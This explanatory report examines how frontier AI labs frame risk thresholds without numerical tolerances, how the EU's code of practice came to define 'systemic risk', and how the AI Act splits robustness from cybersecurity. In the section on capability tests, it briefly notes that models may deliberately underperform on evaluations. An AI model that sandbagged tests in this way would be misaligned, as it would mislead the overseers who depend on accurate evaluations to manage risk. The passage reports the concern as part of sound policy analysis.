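Suppose that some event would kill 1,000 people and has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening in any given year. These numbers are invented. Multiplying them gives the expected harm:

1/10,000 × 1,000 = 0.1 deaths a year

A rare disaster that causes, on average, one death every ten years has the same expected harm as a machine that kills one worker every ten years, but few people would treat the two alike. Regulators therefore often limit the probability of a particular kind of disaster.

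A risk tolerance is the most risk that a company or regulator will accept. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely must have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one such failure in about 114,000 years of flying. According to Ziosi and colleagues, British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

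### From test to safeguard in Google's framework

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and the combined area of automated AI research and models that act against human control.

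1. Google works out the main ways in which a model could lead to severe harm. It then defines a "critical capability level", the minimum set of abilities that a model would need. A model reaches the level for weapons if its help to people with low to medium resources would cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. A risk manager would expect a severity at this point, such as a number of deaths, but the framework does not give one.

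2. Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, Google runs "early warning evaluations" of the relevant abilities. Testers try to give the model the tools and extra computing power that real users might add. Google may skip this step for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers.

3. Google compares the results with an "alert threshold", which it sets slightly below the critical level so that a model does not pass the critical level unnoticed between two rounds of tests. If a model crosses the alert threshold, staff judge how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts if necessary, and draw up a response plan.

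4. A model at the critical level needs safeguards. For security, Google recommends measures that would stop insiders and well-resourced criminal groups from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. To prevent misuse, it may train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor what users do or verify who they are. It then assesses the "residual risk", which is whatever risk remains. A risk manager would want a probability of harm here. Google lists factors that affect the probability, including how likely people are to attempt misuse or get round the safeguards, but does not require a figure.

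5. Google supplements this assessment with a safety case, and an internal governance body decides whether the residual risk is at "an acceptable level". This is where a stated tolerance belongs. The framework has none, and Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

Version 3.1 also added lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. If a model reaches neither kind of level, Google considers its risk acceptable, because it should lack the abilities needed to contribute much to serious harm.

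The term "expected harm" in the first step comes from risk management and refers to the same quantity as the 0.1 deaths a year in the example above. Google has defined its threshold in risk-management terms but does not give the two numbers an outsider would need to check it.

### Why a capability test cannot supply the probability

The invented 1-in-10,000 chance could be the product of three others:

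- a 1-in-50 chance that a competent group tries to use the model for an attack in a given year;
- a 1-in-10 chance that the group gets past the safeguards;
- a 1-in-20 chance that the model's help then turns a failed attack into a successful one.

A capability test provides evidence only about the last of these. If more groups became interested and the first chance rose to 1 in 5, the yearly probability would be 1 in 1,000 and the expected harm one death a year. If better safeguards cut the second chance to 1 in 100, the expected harm would fall to 0.01 deaths a year. The test result would be the same in both cases, although the risk would differ by a factor of 100.

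Even the last of these probabilities is hard to estimate from a test. A model may answer difficult questions about pathogens without being much use to someone working in a makeshift laboratory. A failed test is reassuring, but the testers may not have found everything the model can do. Models may also underperform on purpose, and the weapons chapter of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on "deliberate underperformance".

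Labs can lower the risk from a model without changing its abilities. Restricting access, for example, makes attempted misuse less likely. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Google initially withheld Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the general public. Google's framework reflects this by treating small private releases as potentially much less risky than public ones. The labs therefore consider probability, although their thresholds do not measure it.

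OpenAI also describes its most serious findings in terms of capabilities. In September 2026, *Path to Astra* announced that OpenAI's Astra model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the first of the company's models to do so. This meant that Astra, given the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The finding required OpenAI to apply stronger safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was already rewriting its framework by then.

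Anthropic started with a similar scheme in 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company matched capability levels to required safeguards and promised to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. Anthropic revised the policy substantially in February 2026. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has a chapter on "Risk Reports" and their external review, and puts its notes on the old safety levels in an appendix.

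### Scoring the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) compared twelve companies' frameworks with practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The researchers used 65 weighted criteria in four groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. They scored each company on each criterion from 0%, if its framework did not mention the matter, to 100%. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers divided the initial scoring, and two others reviewed it.

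Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion.

| | Median | Highest score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
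| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

No company stated its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. Some came close to specifying severity. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but did not give the probability it would accept. xAI set a threshold of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage from certain kinds of misuse. Google scored only 10% on describing its tolerance in words, for the phrase "heightened risk of severe harm".

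Stelling and colleagues did the study at SaferAI, an organisation that promotes risk management for AI. They took their criteria from a paper by Campos and colleagues, most of whom were SaferAI staff, and three people worked on both papers. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, which came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the reasoning behind every score, so readers can check whether they favoured G42.

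Stelling and colleagues' choice of criteria probably matters more than any favouritism. The criteria describe how aviation and nuclear power manage risk, so companies that work with capability thresholds were bound to score badly, and the researchers call their benchmark "aspirational". They also scored only what the frameworks promised, and put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, which looks at companies' wider safety practices, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

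The peer ceiling is the study's most useful result, because it rests on commitments that companies have already made. It suggests that most of them could promise much more on governance by adopting what others have already promised. The ceiling is lowest for analysing and evaluating risks, which should include probabilities and tolerances, so copying competitors would help least there.

Some of the scores are now out of date. The study covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and quotes an older Google text that set no explicit acceptance criteria for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Version 3.1 has an acceptance process for that risk, but its standard is again an "acceptable level" without a number.

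### The 2026 review

Ziosi and colleagues' April 2026 review of open problems covers the literature on each stage of risk management and sorts the problems into three types: those on which scientists do not agree, those where AI practice conflicts with or challenges established risk management, and those where people know what to do but are not doing it. The second type includes the question of how to tie acceptance criteria to actual harms. They conclude that emerging safety practices for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, are "often misaligned with, or may undermine, established risk management frameworks". They also point out that capability thresholds suit some risks poorly, such as those to fundamental rights, because a test of what a model can do may not reveal them.

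Much of their criticism concerns "marginal risk", the risk that a model adds compared with some baseline. Under Google's framework, for example, if another company's public model is equally capable and has few safeguards, Google may count the extra risk from its own release as low. European transport regulation also uses comparisons, including a principle that a new system must be at least as safe as the best existing ones. But AI companies choose different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and their competitors' models, and these baselines change over time. Ziosi and colleagues warn that if every company releases a model slightly more dangerous than the last one on the market, each release adds little risk but the total keeps rising.

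They also found a smaller confusion over the term "threat modelling". In cybersecurity, it means working out who might attack a system and how that would harm its users. AI companies sometimes use it to mean working out how their own system might harm everyone else.

The review is not entirely independent of the scoring study, since Henry Papadatos of SaferAI worked on both. But most of his co-authors came from other organisations, including Oxford, MIT and Stanford.

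### Would the numbers mean anything?

The labs' best reply is that putting a probability on an unprecedented event would be false precision. Aviation has decades of flights and accidents to learn from, but there is no comparable record of AI models escaping human control and causing disasters. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of the 1,000-death event at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in a million. The expected harm is one death a year on the first estimate and 0.001 on the second. Averaging them gives about 0.5, so the second expert's estimate has almost no effect beyond halving the first. Ziosi and colleagues take this concern seriously, citing research on how numerical scores can hide uncertainty, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk.

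Campos and colleagues accept that labs cannot yet quantify everything. As a first step, they would have a lab describe a harmful scenario in words and state the highest probability it would accept. Their example is a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure, though that would be very lax as a real limit. To estimate the actual probability, they would divide the scenario into steps and survey experts about each one. In a Delphi survey, for example, experts answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers in between. The experts might name the hacking task a model would have to complete before a criminal gang's odds of getting malware into a large American company rose by ten percentage points. Their answer would connect a test result to a probability, which capability thresholds alone do not do.

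Nuclear engineers use a similar method for accidents that have rarely or never happened, tracing how smaller failures could combine to cause them. But they have failure records for parts such as pumps and valves, and those parts don't adapt to safeguards as attackers do. Ziosi and colleagues consider the limits of expert surveys in this field "underexplored", so the method is promising but unproven.

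The objection about false precision is much stronger against estimates than against tolerances, because a tolerance is a decision about how much risk to accept, not a claim about the world that could be wrong. A lab can make that decision before it can measure the risk accurately. Campos and colleagues argue that labs already make it implicitly when they choose their safeguards, in a way that most outsiders cannot interpret. They think regulators should eventually set the limit, as they do in aviation. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models does not require numbers for the risks it covers. A company can describe a risk as "unlikely" with a "high" impact, which avoids false precision but leaves room to argue about what "unlikely" means.

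### Was "risk" mistranslated?

The parties interpreted "risk" differently, but they did so openly. Google explains its thresholds in a glossary, and SaferAI was already criticising labs in 2024 for having no clear risk tolerance. Misunderstanding would most likely come from borrowed terms such as "residual risk". A regulator who knew these terms from nuclear power might assume that Google had a numerical limit, though reading the framework would correct this.

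Capability thresholds affect decisions, as the stronger safeguards for Astra show. It is harder to show that a rule based on probability would have led to a different decision, because that requires an estimate of the probability, and Stelling and colleagues found no framework that published one for its risk scenarios. The two approaches would differ most clearly in how they treat competitors' behavior. A fixed tolerance would bar a lab from releasing a model that exceeded the limit, however reckless its rivals were, while a marginal-risk rule might allow the release.

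Labs' interests and honest uncertainty explain the missing numbers better than a misunderstanding does. A lab that published a tolerance would in effect announce how many deaths it was prepared to risk. It might also expose itself to penalties, because California's SB 53, the 2025 successor to SB 1047, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. A lab has much less to fear from promising to keep risk at "an acceptable level", because it decides what is acceptable.

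## "Systemic risk": from banking law to the EU code for AI models

Labs set their own thresholds, but European Union law also imposes duties on providers of the most capable models. The meaning of "systemic risk" determines which dangers those duties cover. Lawmakers took the term from banking, applied it to online platforms in 2022 and to AI models in 2024, and changed its meaning each time. Between November 2024 and July 2025, the experts writing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models had to decide which risks counted as systemic, and discrimination was the hardest case.

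### A chain of bank failures

Suppose bank B has lent €12 million to bank A, bank C has lent €12 million to bank B, and B and C can each absorb a loss of €10 million. If A collapses and repays nothing, B fails, and then C fails for the same reason. If each loan had been €8 million, B would have survived and no other bank would have failed. Examining A alone would not reveal this danger, because it depends on what the banks owe one another.

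*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces how the idea of systemic risk entered the law. Economists who studied the bank runs of the 1930s defined it as the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts". A 1990 report by central bankers brought the term into policy. After the 2008 crisis, the EU included it in the 2010 regulation on the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors the financial system as a whole. Article 2(c) of that regulation describes "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously damage the EU's internal market and the real economy.

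Under this demanding definition, a bank that cheats a million customers without endangering other banks does a lot of harm but does not create a systemic risk.

### What the later laws kept and dropped

The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, uses the term without defining it. Article 34 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce four groups of risks:

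- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination;
- harm to public debate, elections and public security;
- harm to public health, minors and people's well-being, and gender-based violence.

The legislators kept finance's concern with scale and spread. They dropped the requirement that something break down, since a platform can harm teenagers while working exactly as designed. They also dropped the requirement that harm pass from one institution to another, since it spreads among a platform's users. According to Hacker and colleagues, critics of the law complain that an open-ended list lets political pressure and bargaining with the platforms determine what "systemic risk" means. It is also unclear whether the "system" at risk is the platform, its recommendation software or society.

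The AI Act does contain a definition. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk has to meet three conditions:

- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" models.
- It has "a significant impact on the Union market", either through reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.
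- It "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which means from a model into the products that other companies build on it.

A separate provision, Article 51, sets out which models have the extra duties. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 1047. The Commission can also designate a model below the EU threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

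| | ESRB Regulation (2010) | Digital Services Act (2022) | AI Act (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of systemic risk | Disruption of the financial system | No definition, four groups of risks | Risk specific to the most advanced capabilities |
| How harm spreads | Between institutions and markets | Among a platform's users | From a model into products built on it |
| Who or what the law singles out | The financial system as a whole | Services with 45 million monthly EU users | Models presumed to qualify above 10^25 operations |
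| Discrimination | Not covered | Covered explicitly | Disputed |

The AI Act's focus on the market comes from financial law, and its focus on reach and fundamental rights resembles the Digital Services Act. The condition about the most advanced models is new and reverses the financial idea. In the bank example, the danger came from loans between banks, whereas under Article 3(65) it comes from the abilities of a single model. Hacker and colleagues also make this objection, and add that the definition can miss failures that several models share. For instance, if many institutions rely on models trained on similar data, they may all make the same mistake at once.

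### Four drafts of the code

Under the AI Act, the code of practice should identify the type and nature of the systemic risks. Independent experts appointed by the AI Office wrote the code as chairs and vice-chairs of working groups. They included Marta Ziosi, who later co-wrote the 2026 review of frontier AI risk management, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. About 1,000 people and organisations took part, and the companies that make models had separate workshops.

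| Draft | Risks that signatories had to treat as systemic | Place of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Required |
| December 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN weapons; harmful manipulation; illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | Required |
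| March 2025 | Cyber offence; CBRN weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | On a list "for potential consideration" |
| July 2025 | CBRN weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | An example to draw on when looking for further risks |

The European Commission published the first draft of the code on 14 November 2024, according to MLex's *Draft of EU General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice published by Commission* (2024). Under this draft, signatories "will treat" six kinds of risk as systemic. The drafters wrote this list before settling the definition of systemic risk, and directly below it they asked readers which criteria should decide whether a risk is systemic.

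The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published on 19 December 2024, set out its criteria for selecting systemic risks, including that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities and that the company making the model be able to assess it. The draft placed automated AI research under loss of oversight and kept discrimination on the list only where it was illegal and large-scale. A second tier of "additional risks for consideration" included privacy, surveillance and images of child sexual abuse. The AI Office added a note saying that "systemic risk" had to mean the same for every company, including those that did not sign the code, so the list might belong in official guidelines.

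The second draft still listed discrimination among the risks that signatories must treat as systemic, although Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, date its demotion to that draft. The change came in the third draft, published on 11 March (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025), which listed discrimination, privacy and sexual abuse images as examples of "other types of risks", from which a company might select some for assessment. The drafters explained in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that they had "sharpened" the main list to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They called some of the removed risks serious, but thought other laws dealt with them better, including the Digital Services Act and the AI Act's own rules for high-risk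 systems.

The final text of 10 July 2025, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is a compromise. Signatories must always assess the four specified risks. They must also list other risks that could be systemic, drawing on examples that include discrimination and privacy, and then decide which of them are. Companies must therefore look for risks to rights, but a company may decide that discrimination is not specific to high-impact capabilities and stop there. The text still favours the four specified risks, which companies must assess without first deciding whether they are systemic, although Torchio and Goodger welcome it as a version that no longer ranks systemic risks.

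The four specified risks also match the areas that Google's safety framework covered in April 2026, so a lab with such a framework could meet much of the code in terms it already used. Labs were revising their frameworks while the experts were drafting the code, so the match does not show who influenced whom.

### What each side thought the law meant

In a statement published with the final chapter, the chairs and vice-chairs called the link to the most advanced capabilities the "core component" of the legal definition. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, and they wanted the Commission to declare that it would enforce them only for risks specific to the frontier.

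In March 2025 the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act and the representative of the Spanish presidency, which had negotiated for the member states, wrote to the Commission to object strongly to the third draft. They said their agreement was never meant to make the assessment of rights risks voluntary. In their view the drafters had confused the question of which models fall under the rules with the question of which risks the makers of those models must assess. They argued that advanced capabilities or wide reach determine only whether a model is covered. Once it is, its maker has to assess every kind of harm that the definition mentions, much as a large platform does under the Digital Services Act.

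This reading fits Article 51, which classifies models, but is hard to reconcile with Article 3(65), where the word "specific" describes the risk itself. The drafters' reading is also hard to reconcile with part of the Act, as CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out. Recital 110, in the Act's explanatory preamble, lists harmful bias and discrimination among the risks these models pose. A recital cannot override an article, but it is good evidence of what the legislators had in mind.

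CDT, a digital-rights group, also doubted that other laws would fill the gap. Most of the AI Act's protections for rights apply to finished systems, and a product built on a powerful model may fall outside the high-risk categories. Because the third draft had moved discrimination off the main list of risks, companies did not have to define an unacceptable level of it, and outside assessors had to examine it only if the company itself had identified it as a risk.

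Sixteen organisations and individuals, including the 5Rights Foundation and the Ada Lovelace Institute, made a similar case in *Civil society's urgent warning*. The drafters' explanatory notes had argued that the code should build on safety frameworks many companies already used. The sixteen replied that, with one exception, those frameworks did not seriously address human rights or child abuse images, so a code modelled on them would have the same gap. They also rejected the idea that rights risks arise only in finished products, because the way a company trains and fine-tunes a model affects its biases.

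The companies wanted narrower duties. Hacker and colleagues describe the concern that including rights risks would create more uncertainty and make costs harder to calculate. This concern has some merit, because a lab can test whether a model finds security flaws without knowing who will use it, but whether a biased answer leads to illegal discrimination depends partly on what an employer does with it. The December draft's criterion that model makers should be able to assess a risk reflects the same difficulty.

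Companies did not all want the same thing, however. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, commented on the first draft in *EU AI Act* and objected to categories of risk with little evidence behind them. It argued that large developers were more likely to be able to afford requirements "more dependent on performance than on results", and that risks with better evidence would probably get too few resources. This argument supports measurable duties, but not a list limited to the dangers of frontier models.

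### Three ways to read "specific"

Hacker and colleagues distinguish three readings of the word, which can be called the category, level and presence readings.

Under the category reading, a kind of risk is systemic only if older or weaker models do not pose it at all. This is too narrow, because older models can also help with cyberattacks and disinformation. It would exclude cyber offence, which every draft listed.

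On the level reading, weaker models may pose the same kind of risk, but its probability and severity must be significantly higher in the most advanced ones. The risk of biological weapons qualifies if a new model gives an attacker much more help than an old one. Hacker and colleagues think this reading prevails legally, because it fits the Act's definition of risk and a recital under which systemic risks increase with capabilities. One odd result is that a serious risk that is equally high in all models is not systemic. A model can also lose its systemic-risk status when better ones appear, even if its users and the harm it does stay the same.

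Discrimination is hard to classify on the level reading because the evidence is mixed. Hacker and colleagues cite work in which larger models with further training showed less explicit bias, and other work in which implicit bias grew with model size. CDT cites a study in which larger models understood African-American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. Hacker and colleagues conclude that discrimination qualifies, partly because more people use and trust advanced models.

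An invented example shows the weakness of that last step. An older hiring model screens 1 million applicants a year from a disadvantaged group and shortlists them at a rate 2 percentage points lower than other equally qualified applicants, so they lose 20,000 places on shortlists. A newer model halves the gap to 1 point but screens 10 million such applicants, so they lose 100,000 places. The harm is five times greater although the model is less biased. The increase comes from the model's popularity, but Article 3(65) requires the risk to be specific to capabilities. The definition mentions reach separately, as one source of market impact.

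On the presence reading, a capability counts as high-impact if the most advanced models have it, even if other models do too. Generating text would count, so discrimination and false statements could both be systemic risks. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open rule like this, but they concede that it does not fit the Act. If ordinary text generation were a high-impact capability, there would be little point in using benchmarks and computing power to identify such capabilities.

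### A biased hiring model under the three laws

Suppose the older hiring model took 3 × 10^24 operations to train, less than a third of the AI Act's threshold. A software company has built a product on it, and 2,000 European employers use the product to rank applicants.

Under the ESRB Regulation this is not a systemic risk, because it does not disrupt the financial system. It does not fit the general idea of a breakdown well either, because recruitment carries on. The employers all make the same error, much as banks may all hold the same bad asset.

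The Digital Services Act explicitly covers this type of harm, but it probably doesn't cover this company, which does not run a platform or search engine with 45 million monthly users. If a networking site of that size used the model to recommend candidates, the site, not the model's maker, would have to assess the discrimination.

The AI Act's presumption does not apply to the model. The Commission could still designate it because of its impact, and its maker, if it had signed the code, would then have to consider discrimination. On the level reading, the maker could reply that the bias is no worse in the most advanced models than in its own, and so is not specific to the most advanced ones.

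The Act's separate rules for high-risk systems cover hiring software, but not before December 2027. CDT also points out that the risk-management duty covers only risks that the system's provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, and concludes that bias in the underlying model would not be covered. This goes a little too far, since the provider could test the software's rankings, adjust them or choose another model. Employers also remain subject to ordinary equality law. But none of the three laws' provisions on systemic risk clearly requires the model's maker to look for the bias.

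Hacker and colleagues propose that the AI Act separate two decisions that its definition combines. The law would first define what makes a risk systemic, whatever model it comes from, and then set out which companies have duties. Legislators could still exempt a small company to spare it the cost of those duties, without implying that its model was harmless.

### The code and the threshold in 2026

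In June 2026, Hacker and colleagues presented a paper that still treated the July 2025 text as the current code. According to Torchio and Goodger, most Western makers of general-purpose models had backed the code by September 2025, and only one of the largest companies had refused to sign. The AI Office gave signatories a one-year grace period, which ended in August 2026. The next review is due by 2027, and Torchio and Goodger want discrimination added to the list of risks then.

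The code lists only four risks, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that its safety chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices". For each risk, a signatory must develop scenarios, test the model, estimate probability and severity, and decide before release whether the result is acceptable.

The chairs and vice-chairs warned in 2025 that the compute threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, though they had written the code for a handful of companies. They suggested raising the threshold, adding measures of capability, or giving companies a quick way to contest the presumption. Hacker and colleagues worry that the threshold also misses smaller models embedded in important services, and that more efficient training has weakened the link between computing power and capability. In June 2026 the threshold was still 10^25, and Hacker and colleagues described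 it as under scrutiny for revision.

### Misreading, lobbying or cost?

The code's drafters knew that the meaning of "systemic risk" was unsettled, because they asked about it in the first draft. It is less clear what the legislators understood. Their letter is weak evidence of what they meant by "specific" when they agreed on the Act, because they wrote it more than a year later. The recital on discrimination is better evidence, and it supports them. They may have approved a definition without noticing that it could exclude one of their own examples. That would be a real translation failure, but establishing it would require negotiating drafts or minutes.

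Whether discrimination was a compulsory item in the code depended on how "systemic risk" was read. It was compulsory in the December 2024 draft and optional in the March 2025 draft, and the final code only partly restored it. It is unknown how much this changed companies' behaviour, since a signatory may still have identified discrimination as a systemic risk through its own analysis.

Lobbying is a plausible cause of the change. Torchio and Goodger report that companies repeatedly threatened not to sign, that American officials tried to influence the talks, and that the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found industry had privileged access to the Commission. The civil society signatories feared that the chairs were under "huge pressure" to keep the code small so that more companies would sign. This shows that companies had a motive and an opportunity to influence the code, but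 not that any company asked for discrimination to be removed from the list. The drafters mentioned difficult trade-offs and legal constraints, and they may have received legal advice or changed their minds.

The Act's wording alone cannot explain the change, because it was the same in December and March, and the drafters had already listed "specific to high-impact capabilities" among their criteria when they kept discrimination in. The cost of assessing discrimination and the need to get companies to sign a voluntary code are more likely reasons, and the word "specific" gave the drafters a legal basis for acting on them.

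## "Robustness": one engineering term, two legal duties

The AI Act sets requirements for how well high-risk systems, such as hiring software, must work, and one of them is "robustness". Machine-learning researchers already had a meaning for the word and a way to measure it. The Act uses "robustness" for only part of what they mean and puts the rest under "cybersecurity".

### What researchers measure

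To a machine-learning researcher, a model is robust if it keeps performing well when its inputs differ from its training data or when someone tampers with them. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) divides the research by these two causes of failure.

Non-adversarial robustness concerns causes that nobody intends. The main one is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. If a hospital buys a new X-ray machine, for example, the images may look slightly different from the old ones. A model can also cause the shift itself, as when a film recommender changes what its users like and their new tastes become its input. Random noise in the data is another unintended cause.

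Adversarial robustness concerns deliberate attacks. An attacker may be able to make a model give a wrong answer by changing the pixels of an image so slightly that nobody notices. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. Some use "adversarial robustness" more broadly, to include defences against people who corrupt the training data or copy the model.

The usual measure is the same in both cases:

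fall in accuracy = accuracy on clean data − accuracy on altered data

A model is more robust the less its accuracy falls under distribution shift or attack. A hypothetical classifier that looks for tumours in medical images might get 94% of clean test images right, 81% of images from a new scanner and 40% of images that an attacker has altered. A researcher would report a fall of 13 percentage points under distribution shift and 54 points under attack, and would also describe the attack, because a stronger one might have reduced accuracy further.

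The drop in accuracy is a poor guide on its own. A classifier that scored 60% on clean images and 58% on images from the new scanner would lose only 2 points. By this measure it is the more robust of the two, even though it is much less accurate on both sets of images. Some researchers have found that training a model to be more robust makes it less accurate on clean data, while others think a model can be both robust and accurate.

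### How Article 15 divides the term

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires them to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires them to be "resilient" against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance, and specifically mentions adversarial examples. Nolte and colleagues conclude that paragraph 4 covers accidental causes and paragraph 5 covers deliberate ones.

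| Test images (invented figures) | Accuracy | Fall | Researchers' term | Duty in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94% | – | Accuracy | Accuracy, 15(1) and 15(3) |
| From a new scanner | 81% | 13 points | Non-adversarial robustness | Robustness, 15(4) |
| Altered by an attacker | 40% | 54 points | Adversarial robustness | Cybersecurity, 15(5) |

Article 15 sets no pass mark for any of these rows. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which metric it used. For the 13-point fall, the provider would have to show that it did what it could, given the system's purpose and the state of the art. For example, it might have trained the classifier on images from several scanners, or arranged for a doctor to read any image the classifier could not handle. For the 54-point fall, the provider's defences must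 suit "the relevant circumstances and the risks", so a lot would depend on whether an attacker could realistically get at the images.

On a literal reading, the smaller fall comes under the stricter duty, because "as resilient as possible" demands more than "resilient". Nolte and colleagues suggest that the duty is stricter because providers have more control over errors and faults than over attackers. That explanation fits a programming error better than a new scanner, which the hospital chooses.

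A test can't always show which duty applies, because that depends on intent. A faint pattern of pixels could come from a faulty detector or an attacker, and the classifier would make the same mistake either way. Even when an act is deliberate, it can be hard to tell which duty covers it. A hospital employee with permission to edit images might alter them to commit insurance fraud, but may not count as an "unauthorised third party".

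Paragraph 4 also covers systems that keep learning after their release. Their own biased outputs can end up in their new training data, and providers must reduce the risk of such feedback loops. Machine learning researchers who study this kind of bias usually work on fairness, which has traditionally been a separate field from robustness.

### From the 2019 guidelines to the 2021 draft

The European Union did not always separate attacks from robustness. Nolte and colleagues trace the change through three documents.

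The 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, written by an expert group appointed by the European Commission, included resilience to attack in the principle of "technical robustness and safety". The guidelines did not use the word "cybersecurity" for this principle. The Commission's 2020 White Paper also put attacks under "robustness and accuracy". The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act was the first of the three to separate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and it moved attacks to cybersecurity.

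Some of the old wording is still in the final Act. Recital 27, part of the explanatory preamble, refers back to the 2019 guidelines and lists resilience against "attempts to alter the use or performance of the AI system" under "technical robustness". This is adversarial robustness, which Article 15 puts under cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues think the phrase is probably left over from drafting. Recitals create no duties, but the EU's Court of Justice gives them considerable weight, so a provider or its opponent in court could cite Recital 27 to argue that "robustness" still has its wider meaning.

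Their account shows when the meaning changed but not why. One possible reason is that the EU already had cybersecurity laws, agencies and certificates that the new Act could use, whereas "robustness" was new to EU legislation.

### Certificates, systems and lifecycles

One practical problem that Nolte and colleagues identify comes from the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which defines cybersecurity as the activities needed to protect systems and people from cyberthreats, which can include accidents. The AI Act limits cybersecurity to deliberate acts, but it also presumes that a high-risk system certified under the Cybersecurity Act meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. Nolte and colleagues argue that this presumption suggests the older, wider definition also applies to the AI Act. If so, an accidental failure could come under both duties.

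The conflict is probably manageable. A certificate counts only for the Article 15 requirements it covers. The AI Act has a similar shortcut for products that comply with the EU's general cybersecurity rules for digital products. According to *Recital 77* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, this shortcut applies "without prejudice" to the requirements on robustness and accuracy. The imaginary provider could therefore use it for the 54-point fall, if the assessment covered attacks of that kind, but would still have to address the 13-point fall separately.

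A bigger difficulty is that Article 15 regulates systems, whereas researchers mostly test models. A system also includes sensors, databases, a user interface and any checks on what goes in and comes out. Suppose the hospital's software recognises 90% of the new scanner's images as unfamiliar and sends them to a doctor, who reads 95% of them correctly. The classifier reads the rest and is still right 81% of the time. The accuracy of the whole system is

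0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 81% = 93.6%

That is almost as good as the classifier's 94% on clean images, so the system is robust even though the model is not. The system achieves this by handing most of the work back to a doctor, which the hospital may not have expected when it bought the software.

Nolte and colleagues think providers have to assess each component separately and then combine the results. But to calculate the 93.6%, one needs to know which images the check lets through as well as the component scores, because the classifier might do unusually badly on those images.

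The Act also requires systems to perform "consistently" throughout their "lifecycle", and defines neither word. Researchers often measure variation over time by the variance of a metric such as accuracy. If low variance counted as consistency, a classifier that scored 81% every month would be more consistent than one that moved between 90% and 94%. A sensible test would also need a minimum score and a limit on variation.

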